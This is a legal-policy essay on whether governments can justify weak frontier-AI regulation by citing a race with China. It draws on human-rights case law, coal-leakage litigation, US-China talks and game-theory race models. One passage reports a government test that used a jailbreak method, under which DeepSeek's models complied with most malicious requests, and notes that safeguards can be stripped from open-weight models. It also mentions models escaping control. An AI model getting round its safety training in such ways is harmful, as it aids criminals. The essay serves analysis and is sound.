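Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of its obligations during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why.

Derogation is of almost no use to a government making the race argument where lives are at stake. Article 15 forbids any derogation from the right to life except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war. The UN Covenant also forbids derogation from the right to life, without that exception. A government could still derogate from Article 8, on which the Swiss climate case was decided.

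The state would first have to show an emergency. In the *Greek Case* (1969), brought after army officers seized power in Athens, the European Commission of Human Rights said that an emergency must be actual or imminent and affect the whole nation, and that ordinary measures must be plainly inadequate. The Commission put the burden of proof on the government, which failed to meet it. A rivalry that may last for decades hardly fits this description, although an imminent AI-enabled attack on the power grid could.

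The Strasbourg court tends to defer on whether an emergency exists and to examine the response more closely. In *A. and Others*, it accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though no other member state had derogated because of al-Qaeda. But it found Britain's detention of suspects disproportionate and discriminatory, as the House of Lords had already done, because Britain detained only foreigners and left free British suspects whom it considered just as dangerous. In *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996), the court accepted that there was an emergency in south-east Turkey. It still ruled against Turkey for holding a man for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge, because the government had not explained in detail why a judge could not be involved.

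A court hearing the race argument could reason the same way, even without a derogation. It could accept that China is a dangerous rival and still ask why that prevents Britain from making companies report serious incidents.

### The security exclusion in the AI convention

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is more generous to states. They need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of [their] national security interests", and national defence falls outside it altogether. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI, the research exclusion may matter more than the security one, since a model can escape a laboratory before anyone sells it.

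The security exclusion covers activities to protect national security, such as an intelligence agency's use of AI. It is much harder to apply to an ordinary chatbot, even if ministers want its maker to stay ahead of China. The exclusion is also conditional on the activities respecting international law, including human rights.

The treaty binds only states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Sixteen states, including Britain and the United States, had signed it before any ratified it.

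Even if the treaty were in force, it would not change Britain's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. States amend that Convention by adopting protocols to it, whereas the AI treaty is a separate agreement that countries outside Europe can join. Under Article 21 of the AI treaty, nothing in it limits existing human rights obligations. Britain could therefore leave an intelligence agency's AI system outside the treaty and still be liable under the European Convention if it failed to protect people from that system. A government might cite the exclusion as evidence that European states want more freedom on security, but those states also agreed to the condition, which is evidence against that reading.

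### Three promises and the evidence against them

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on three promises that a government would have to prove: that a lead will last, that removing rules will speed up development enough to matter, and that getting ahead will bring more security than weak rules take away. He argues that all three are false.

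Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index on whether a lead in AI lasts. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a popular ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

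These figures are now old, and some exaggerate the convergence, because the gap between the best models shrinks as they approach full marks on a test, even if one is still much better at harder work. If Chinese companies can copy American advances within months, a lead is less valuable, but the claim that they will build whatever America gives up is more plausible. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger against the argument from power than against the argument from substitution.

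His evidence for the promised speed comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision, which cut authorisation time by 40%. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM said that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58% the time it spent clearing outside data for use.

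The sandbox and the drug reviews show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that regulation is faster than having no rules. Abiri's Chinese example is more relevant. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, so the rival in this race is regulated too. But the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, which is serious if the lead is only months long. Many later models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules slow firms down, citing American banking rules that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His evidence supports well-designed rules, but it gives a government no reason to assume that every rule is well designed.

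He tests the promise of security over three periods. He argues that in the near term, weak rules help people who spread forgeries, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved stock markets in May 2023. He considers labels that show where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms rank content, and legal liability, and thinks none of these remedies would work properly without regulation. He fears that over the next few years AI will help more people make biological weapons, and that in the long run there will be systems nobody can control.

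Abiri's argument shows that weak regulation itself harms security, which politicians who invoke the race tend to leave out. It doesn't show that this harm is greater than the harm of falling behind, because he never estimates the two on the same scale. He says early rules on chemical weapons gave compliant countries a lasting advantage, but his main example is a treaty that bound their rivals too. Still, if the government has to prove its case, he doesn't need to show that the promises are always false, only to raise serious doubts that the government can't answer for the rule in question.

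### What a court could ask

Someone challenging weak regulation would first have to identify a real danger and a reasonable measure against it. After that, it makes sense for the government to justify its refusal, since it knows most about its rivals. Strasbourg has reasoned similarly about deaths in custody, where the authorities are often the only ones who know what happened. A court could then ask five questions:

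1. Has the state assessed the danger from frontier AI and compared different ways of reducing it?
2. Does its evidence about rivals concern this particular rule, or only regulation in general?
3. Has it adopted the measures that cost little speed?
4. Has it tried to reach an agreement with its rivals?
5. Could it adopt a stricter rule that depends on what they do?

The Court already asks governments about their assessments, as it did in *Greenpeace Nordic*. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), which people living near Heathrow brought over night flights, the Court said Britain had to carry out appropriate studies before setting the rules, but did not need complete data on every point. For AI, a proper assessment would compare at least a pause, compulsory testing, security rules and no new law. A government that has examined only a pause can't claim to have found that testing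 would be too costly.

If judges ask about the particular rule, a government cannot use evidence against the strictest option to defeat all the others. Evidence that a two-year pause would let China overtake America is almost irrelevant to a duty to report an accident within three days. The reason for rejecting a rule should also be consistent with the government's other policies. If ministers say that testing would take too long, but let companies delay releases for commercial reasons without worrying about China, judges should doubt that speed was the real reason.

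A government will find it hardest to justify refusing measures that barely slow development. A company can report an incident while it carries on with its work. Guarding a model's weights against theft takes staff and money, but it also keeps the rival from getting the model. Testing takes longer, but the American government has already accepted some delay. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Still, a government that accepts a 30-day delay under a voluntary scheme can't easily call the same delay ruinous when it is required by law.

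A conditional rule may suit more expensive measures. The European Union set a precedent in climate policy when it promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever others did, and offered to raise this to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. A state could likewise require testing immediately and limit the training of the most powerful models only once its rivals accepted similar limits. Alternatively, it could adopt the limit now and let ministers suspend it, with parliament's approval, if they showed that a rival was pulling ahead. The second design protects people in the meantime and requires the government to prove that the race has become urgent.

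Either design needs a way to decide whether the rival's rules are comparable. China's security assessments already happen before public release, so a promise to "test when China tests" might take effect at once. An American official could object that those assessments also enforce "core socialist values" and so are partly political censorship. The law would have to specify which dangers the tests must cover, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how to verify the tests.

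### What the talks between America and China would prove

In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), the Court judged whether two hostile governments had tried to cooperate. Gunmen had killed three members of a Turkish Cypriot family in the part of the island that Cyprus controls, and the suspects had fled to the north, which Turkey controls. The Court held that the right to life under Article 2 required both states to take reasonable steps in good faith to cooperate, but did not require them to succeed. It found that Cyprus had done enough and that Turkey had violated Article 2 by returning the Cypriot extradition requests without a reply. Extending this duty from a murder investigation to arms control would be a large step, but the case shows that judges can compare the efforts of two rivals without blaming both equally.

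The International Court of Justice has been more specific about what counts as a genuine effort. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), it said that negotiations are not meaningful if a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". Together, these judgments suggest looking at what each government offered, whom it sent, and how it answered the other side.

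Talks between America and China on AI started badly in Geneva in 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. He proposed that the two countries begin with the narrower subject of how to test models for extreme risks. By then a Chinese laboratory had run such tests, and an Anthropic co-founder had said its results were similar to Anthropic's.

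President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a day after Singer's article appeared. China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that a week later the United States had issued no similar statement. In July the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that Washington sent a working-level adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. That month 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and wants to host in Shanghai. A court shouldn't give China too much credit for this, since a state can found an organisation without offering to limit its own companies.

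The two governments made more progress at the White House in September, when they agreed to hold a dialogue by November and create a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Xi called for safeguards during the visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* recounts that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

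Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

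On this record, the United States could show that it had talked to its rival and obtained something useful. An incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. But the talks would not let Washington use China's refusal as an excuse for failing to limit the most dangerous development. For that, it would need to show that it had proposed a specific limit, with some means of checking compliance, and that China had rejected it. Trump's stated reluctance suggests the opposite. China would face a similar test if it made the race argument, because its call for safeguards would mean little unless China let outsiders check its laboratories.

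Diplomats may have made better offers in private, and a court could hear about them in a closed session, as it can with other secret evidence. It should also give a government credit for refusing a bad bargain. Singer thinks America should reject any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese promises about safety, and turning one down would not mean that a state had failed to seek agreement.

### Too hard for judges, or too easy for governments

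Supporters of racing can fairly object that judges are bad at strategy. Few judges could say whether a six-month delay would expose a country to attack, and the evidence might be too sensitive even for a closed court. A European government would be unwise to send an international court the details of a cryptographic flaw like those Anthropic and OpenAI found, just to defend its AI law. Litigation is also slow, and by the end of a case as long as the Swiss one, any evidence about who led in AI would be too old to be useful.

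This is a good reason for judges neither to order nor to forbid a pause in AI development, but a weaker reason for them to avoid the other questions. A judge doesn't need to predict the balance of power to see that a government never assessed the danger or has no law on reporting incidents. National courts can also act much faster than Strasbourg and are better able to handle secrets.

People who want strict regulation have the opposite worry, that courts will defer so much that the duty no longer constrains governments. In *Hatton*, a smaller panel of the Court first ruled against Britain because the government had not seriously studied the harm to people's sleep or the economic value of night flights. The Grand Chamber reversed this by 12 votes to 5 and found it reasonable to assume that the flights helped the economy at least to some extent. A government could meet such a standard for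 AI by commissioning a report from experts who already favour racing. It could then keep the key evidence secret, attend a few summits and promise to legislate when China does.

This worry seems more serious than the first, because the government controls most of the evidence and gains from keeping its claim vague. Courts could reduce the danger by refusing to accept the race as a reason to avoid measures that barely slow anyone down. For measures that cause more delay, they could require an independent body with access to the secret evidence to review the government's claim about once a year. A sound forecast about a rival's models may be wrong six months later, so a government shouldn't be able to rely on it indefinitely.

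## Would rivals build the same systems anyway?

The substitution claim is a prediction about rivals. A government that says "China would build it anyway" could mean that China would build a system with the same abilities, that it would do so at about the same time, or that its system would have the same safeguards. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company is about to release a model that can help criminals break into hospitals' computers. A Chinese company will release an equally capable one seven months later. If an American law makes the American model safe, the criminals have to wait for the Chinese one. Over two years they have a useful model for 17 months instead of 24, so the share of the danger that the rival puts back is

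17 ÷ 24 ≈ 71%

If the Chinese model also refuses half of the criminals' requests, the share falls to about 35%. So a government can't show that the law would be useless just by showing that China can build the model.

A criminal needs only one capable model, so a Chinese model can take the place of an American one. But every company that builds a system it could lose control of adds to the risk of an accident. If America restrained its companies, it would remove their share of that risk, even though Chinese laboratories would still create theirs. China would cancel that gain only if it responded by building more, or by building less carefully. When Scott Bessent said that "the Chinese won't pause", he predicted only that China would carry on as before.

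### The same argument about coal and oil

Mining companies have long argued that if they don't mine one coal deposit, someone else will mine another. This argument is closer to the race argument than the drop-in-the-ocean argument is, because a company can make it even about a very large mine.

In *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to open a mine near Gloucester, New South Wales, to produce coking coal for steelmaking. Its customers would have released at least 36 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by burning the coal, about 20 times as much as the mine itself. The company's economist, Brian Fisher, said that if Australia refused permission, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He thought emissions could even rise, because Australian mines had stricter standards.

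Judge Brian Preston found that the company had not proved this. Experts on both sides agreed that other Australian mines, working or already approved, could supply the coal, so production was unlikely to move abroad. It was also uncertain whether India or Indonesia would approve new mines, since both had made climate commitments and might follow Australia's example. The company offered no evidence about how prices would affect any of this.

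The point about other Australian mines answers the fear that dirtier foreign mines would take over, but it also partly supports the claim that someone else would supply the coal. Preston had another reason, which doesn't depend on the market. He held that unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because some other, uncertain project might cause it too. That makes sense for a judge deciding whether to permit one mine. It is less convincing for a state with a duty to reduce a danger, because the state has to consider whether its refusal would reduce that danger. Preston would in any case have refused the mine for its effects on the landscape and the local community alone.

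Two years earlier, an American court had rejected the same argument on economic grounds. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the bureau, which manages federal land, had approved four coal leases in Wyoming covering 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the national supply. It assumed that refusing the leases would not affect emissions, because other mines would replace all of the coal at no significant extra cost. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called this the "perfect substitution assumption" and found it irrational, because replacement coal would cost more and power companies burn less coal when its price rises.

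The agency had no data on where the replacement coal would come from, and it had relied on a government forecast that contradicted its position. In that forecast, coal use in 2030 was 16% lower if the price was 52% higher. These figures only partly support the environmentalists, because if such a large price rise cuts use by only 16%, other mines would probably have replaced much of the lost coal, though not all of it. The ruling was also narrow, since the judges told the agency to redo its analysis but left the leases in place. The agency could still choose the more harmful option if it gave rational reasons.

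An English judge dealt with a similar claim in September 2024. The owner of a planned coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria said that each tonne it dug would mean exactly one tonne less was mined elsewhere, according to the law firm Richard Buxton's *Successful Challenge to Cumbria Coal Mine*. The campaign group Friends of the Earth disputed this with evidence, and the minister approved the mine without properly resolving the dispute. Landmark Chambers' *High Court Quashes Whitehaven Coal Mine Permission* says the judge overturned the approval partly because the minister had reached inconsistent and irrational conclusions about how much coal from elsewhere the mine would replace. Both firms acted for challengers in the case, though the government had conceded before the trial that the approval was unlawful.

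American officials risk a similar inconsistency. President Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot", while Bessent implies that China would build whatever America gave up. Both can be true, but a larger American lead means China would need longer to build the same systems.

Judges don't always side with the challengers. In *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia considered a minister's reasoning about future global emissions and the extension of two coal mines. The environmental group lost, according to Environmental Justice Australia's *Court dismisses appeals in Living Wonders climate cases* (2024).

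In *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (October 2025), the European Court of Human Rights heard arguments about substitution but did not rule on it. The case concerned ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. About 95% of the emissions from Norwegian petroleum come from burning it abroad. Norway told the Court that its gas could be a climate-friendly substitute for coal, and Norway's Supreme Court had called the exports' net effect on global emissions complicated and controversial. The campaigners replied that such calculations rested on uncertain assumptions, and that a state which licenses extraction controls whether the fuel stays underground.

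The Court found no violation, because Norway would have to assess the climate effects before it allowed extraction. But it held that the assessment must at least count the emissions from burning the fuel, at home and abroad. It also held that the need for further permits did not break the causal link between exploration and extraction. A government therefore has to state the full emissions from its exports before it can try to show how much would occur anyway because others would supply the fuel.

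Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, criticise the Court for letting Norway delay its assessment until companies had found the oil and were ready to extract it. A state that assessed an AI model only when its maker was ready to sell it would have the same problem. By then, the company would have spent the money to develop it, and the model might already be dangerous inside the laboratory.

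### How much replacement would cancel a cut

Economists have often estimated substitution in climate policy. They measure it as carbon leakage, which is the rise in emissions abroad that a policy causes, divided by the cut it achieves at home. Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies and found leakage of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% if countries also charged for the carbon in imports.

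If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and leakage is *L*, the world's emissions fall by

100 × (1 − *L*)

If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes, world emissions fall by 86 tonnes at 14% leakage, 75 at 25%, and 10 even at 90%. The cut raises world emissions only if leakage is above 100%, which is possible in theory. In one version of a model by Mustafa Babiker (2005), so much heavy industry moved abroad that leakage reached 130%. At that rate, a cut of 100 tonnes would have added 30 tonnes to the world total.

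Most of these figures come from models rather than observation. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage in trade data for European manufacturing and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused any. But carbon was cheap in the years they studied, and many factories received free permits, so a much stricter policy might have had a different effect.

Leakage is usually higher when a country stops selling fuel than when it stops burning it, because other producers can sell to the same customers. Erickson and Lazarus (2014) estimated that each extra barrel of oil from the proposed Keystone XL pipeline would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. Other producers would therefore replace roughly 40% of each barrel that stayed in the ground. A measure that keeps 60% of its effect would still pass the real-prospect test.

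There is no accepted leakage rate for frontier AI, and coal's rate would be the wrong one to use. A tonne of coal can be burned only once, so a rival mine has to dig another tonne for each one it replaces, but a model can be copied for almost nothing. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a capable model, every criminal in the world who lacks an American one can use it instead. Leakage for misuse could therefore be close to zero until the release and close to 100% afterwards, which makes the release date much more important than the date a rival mine opens.

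### How far behind the followers are

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later, one of the quickest responses.

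This is good evidence that China can build systems with roughly the same abilities. A government making the race argument only needs to claim that Chinese companies keep catching up, even if they never lead. The evidence on timing helps it less. Seven months, used well, gives software makers time to repair flaws before criminals have a tool that finds them, and lets governments learn from the leader's model what to expect from the next one. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed that a single new model can break into a network that was safe from earlier ones.

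Comparisons like Epoch's cover only models that outsiders can test. A contest for military advantage might depend on systems that companies or armies keep secret, and the gap between rivals' secret systems could be wider or narrower than the gap Epoch measures. A government with good intelligence might know how large it is.

### What followers take from leaders

The seven-month gap applies while American companies keep advancing. It doesn't measure how fast Chinese companies would advance if the Americans slowed down, because followers learn a great deal from leaders.

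Arbel and Tokson describe several ways this happens. Companies publish their methods, as Google did in a 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also publish whole models, and DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama. Others train their models on answers from a leading company's models without permission. Anthropic says three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

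A leading AI company can help its rivals even if it publishes nothing. Researchers had long wondered whether giving a model more time to think would make it much more capable. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release showed that this could work, so competitors knew the approach was worth funding.

If American companies stopped building more powerful models, Chinese companies would lose much of this help. They could still copy existing models and would probably reach today's frontier within months. After that, they would have to choose between uncertain approaches themselves and pay for the failures. The substitution claim is therefore stronger for systems that already exist than for new ones. Yet the rules that politicians most often reject by citing China, such as a pause in training, apply to systems that nobody has built yet.

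It is hard to say how much slower the followers would be. Chinese researchers do more than copy, and Meta reportedly assembled teams to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared. Arbel and Tokson suggest that o1 helped Chinese laboratories in a lasting way. Before o1, much of the American lead came from chips, data and money. Afterwards, better algorithms mattered more, and Chinese researchers could compete on those. They would still have that knowledge during an American pause, so a pause would probably slow China somewhat but not stop it.

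Compulsory testing, by contrast, would hardly slow followers in the long run. An American company that tests a model for a month before releasing it still gives its rivals the same methods and answers, only a month later. But the company would also give up very little that rivals could replace.

Knowledge about hardware spreads much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson's main exception to their argument is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. A lead in this technology has lasted for decades because it depends on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced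 chips.

The US government therefore has some control over whether China can build the same systems. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than those previously allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. There may be good commercial or diplomatic reasons for such sales, but a government that permits them can't treat China's progress as something that would happen whatever America did. It would have to show that China would have managed nearly as well without the sales. It could point to Huawei, which makes its own chips, and to smuggling.

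### What China itself regulates

A rival's system may also have different safeguards. China's security assessments cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, and the rules of August 2023 expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment under these rules.

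The assessment also concentrates on other dangers. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies should test for, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated content. China does regulate AI, and complying takes companies time and money, but these rules do little about the dangers that matter most for the race argument.

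Chinese officials recognise the danger that AI could escape human control or help people make biological or nuclear weapons. The second version of a national AI safety framework, published in September 2025, covers both risks, though it is guidance rather than law. In July 2025 the government also proposed an international action plan that called for cooperation on testing and safety standards. Neither document requires a Chinese company to stop training a dangerous model, but they make it harder to assume that China would refuse all limits.

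In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's and American models using a common method of getting round safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A difference that large is unlikely to come from bias alone, although the testers work for a government that wants its own companies to win.

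For misuse, this supports the race argument. If an American model refuses to help a criminal, they can use a Chinese model with weaker safeguards as soon as one is good enough, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. But the same result is a poor reason to weaken American safeguards, which still protect people during the months before the Chinese model catches up. The comparison also suggests that misuse would be a useful subject for talks, because Chinese hospitals and banks have as much to fear from such criminals as American hospitals and banks do.

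### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 the two countries and many others signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union broke the treaty almost from the start. It secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had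 existed.

Supporters of racing can fairly cite this as a case in which a rival built the weapons anyway. The Soviet Union did so despite American restraint and its own signature on a treaty. An AI agreement without inspections could fail in the same way, especially as outsiders can't tell from looking at a data centre what is being trained there.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a weaker example of substitution, however. It was already decades old when Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969, and there is little sign that Moscow expanded it because the Americans had stopped. Some Soviet officials believed that the Americans had never stopped and that Nixon's announcement was a trick. They thought they were keeping up with a rival, so inspections of American laboratories might have weakened their case for continuing.

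Nixon's decision also had an advantage that didn't depend on Soviet good faith. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that American research was developing a cheap weapon that other countries could easily copy. A country with nuclear weapons had little to gain from such a weapon. By ending the programme, the United States stopped producing discoveries that poorer enemies might have stolen or repeated. The same reasoning applies to AI if followers depend on leaders, but less strongly, because companies have already published so much.

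The comparison is limited because Nixon's advisers thought the United States would lose little by giving up germ weapons. They considered them unreliable and believed the American nuclear arsenal would deter an attack without them. Few generals would say the same of giving up frontier AI. The accident at Sverdlovsk is still relevant. The people who died there were Soviet citizens, and by closing its own programme the United States had removed the risk of a similar accident in an American weapons plant, even though the Soviet programme continued.

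### What this means for different states

For the United States, the evidence supports a limited version of the substitution claim. China would probably match most of today's models within a year, often with weaker safeguards. An American rule meant to keep an existing ability away from criminals would therefore delay them by months rather than years. It is much less clear that China would build the next generation of systems at the same speed without American discoveries, model outputs and chips. Making American laboratories safer would still reduce the risk of accidents even if China kept building, unless American restraint made Chinese laboratories more reckless. China could make the same claim about the United States, with better evidence on timing, since American companies are usually ahead.

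The claim is stronger for a country with a middle-sized AI industry, such as France, home of the AI company Mistral. If France forbade Mistral to train a new model, most of its customers could switch at once to an American or Chinese one, and foreign laboratories would lose little that they needed. Britain has more influence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move some of the work abroad, much as a steel company can move a furnace. Neither country can do much alone to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but both can regulate what companies sell to their people, wherever those companies are based or build their models, as the European Union does with its AI Act.

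Moldova has no frontier developer, so regulating AI there would not stop any work that a rival could take over. Moldova can't decide whether anyone builds a dangerous system, and it would be unfair to blame it for failing to prevent one. But however many models China builds, Moldova can still require its own hospitals to test the ones they use.

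## Does one state's restraint make its own people safer?

Even if a rival replaces only part of what a state gives up, that state's people could still end up worse off, because the rival might also gain power over them. Strict rules make people safer on balance if

fall in risk from the state's own systems > rise in risk from the rival's systems + (added chance that the rival leads × chance that its lead causes equal harm)

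"Equal harm" here means harm to the state's people as bad as the disaster the rules are meant to prevent. The part in brackets is the security externality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict rules cut the risk of a disaster from a state's own AI from 3% to 1%. The rival takes more chances in response, so the risk from its systems rises from 3% to 3.5%. The chance that the rival leads rises from 20% to 30%. The rules remove 2 percentage points of risk and add back 0.5, so they gain 1.5 points, against a rise of 10 points in the chance of a rival lead. They break even if the chance of equal harm under a rival lead is

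1.5 ÷ 10 = 15%

Below 15%, the rules make people safer. Above it, they make people less safe.

The answer depends largely on how much the rules raise the chance of a rival lead. If that chance rose only from 20% to 22%, the rules would help unless a rival lead had more than a 75% chance of causing equal harm. If it rose from 20% to 50%, that threshold would fall to 5%. A rule is responsible only for the increase it causes in the chance of a rival lead, though politicians usually argue about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

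### Models in which a shared disaster deters nobody

Researchers have tried to answer this question with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Many of their models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the version of that model given in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, and more safety makes one less likely.

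Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the loser gets nothing even if no disaster happens. The weaker team then has no reason to take any safety precautions. If the stronger team is 0.4 ahead, it can choose a safety level of about 0.4 and still win. If the safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.8 would reduce it to 20%. This supports the argument for protecting a lead so that the leader can be careful. But in the model, a disaster is also no worse than losing, so a team that expects to lose will risk everyone's lives for any chance of winning.

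Some early models left out shared danger. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers are slower and pay extra costs, but the risk falls only on the careless ones. That could describe a company whose faulty product ruins its own business, but not loss of control over AI, which would also hurt the countries that had held back.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts shared danger at the centre and gets the bleakest result. The model, which first appeared in December 2025, has two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the AI does what its makers intended, and the state that deployed it gains *V*. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, which costs each of them *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

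leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large that loss would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has a 50% chance of working safely, deployment costs 10 and ruin would mean a loss of 100. A state would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than 20, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 120. Between those values it deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a bigger loss if its rival deploys instead. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin were 1,000, the range would run from 20 to 1,020, so a greater danger would make reckless deployment more common.

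This result depends on the rival in Tan's model always deploying if a state waits, with the same chance of disaster, so that waiting removes no danger. Tan assumes this complete substitution rather than showing it. If there were only an 80% chance that the rival would deploy, the size of the disaster would matter again. In the same example, a state would then prefer to lead only if the prize was worth more than 40, or more than 220 if the loss from ruin were 1,000.

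Tan adds that a state may race because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. It then gains a "saviour premium", equal to the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of building AI that works safely. If those chances are 60% for the state and 50% for its rival, and ruin is a loss of 100, the premium is 10. The American tests that found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models give American officials some reason to trust their own country's safety work more. But the premium exists only while American systems really are safer, so a government that relies on it has a reason to keep its safety rules strict.

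Tan suggests either imposing a large penalty on whoever deploys an unsafe system or guaranteeing the loser of the race a share of the prize. If the two sides split the prize equally, neither has a reason to deploy first. But no authority could collect such a penalty from the United States or China, and a domestic law would bind only one of them. A guaranteed share would need a treaty, and the loser would have to trust the winner to keep it.

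### Models in which restraint can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) found that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and make their system completely safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of disaster. A state that pauses is more likely to lose but can still win. The value of a safe win is set at 1, and the harm from a disaster can be much greater than that.

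The table applies their formulas to a hostile rivalry in which a safe loss is worth nothing, with their measure of technological uncertainty set at 0.1 and the clear leader's advantage set at 0.2 in their units of capability.

| State | Chance of winning if both race | Chance of winning if it pauses alone | Chance of disaster if it pauses alone | Pausing alone pays if a disaster costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
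| Clear leader | 88% | 62% | 6% | 1.4 |
| Equal of its rival | 50% | 18% | 12% | 8.9 |
| Clear follower | 12% | 3% | 15% | 16.4 |

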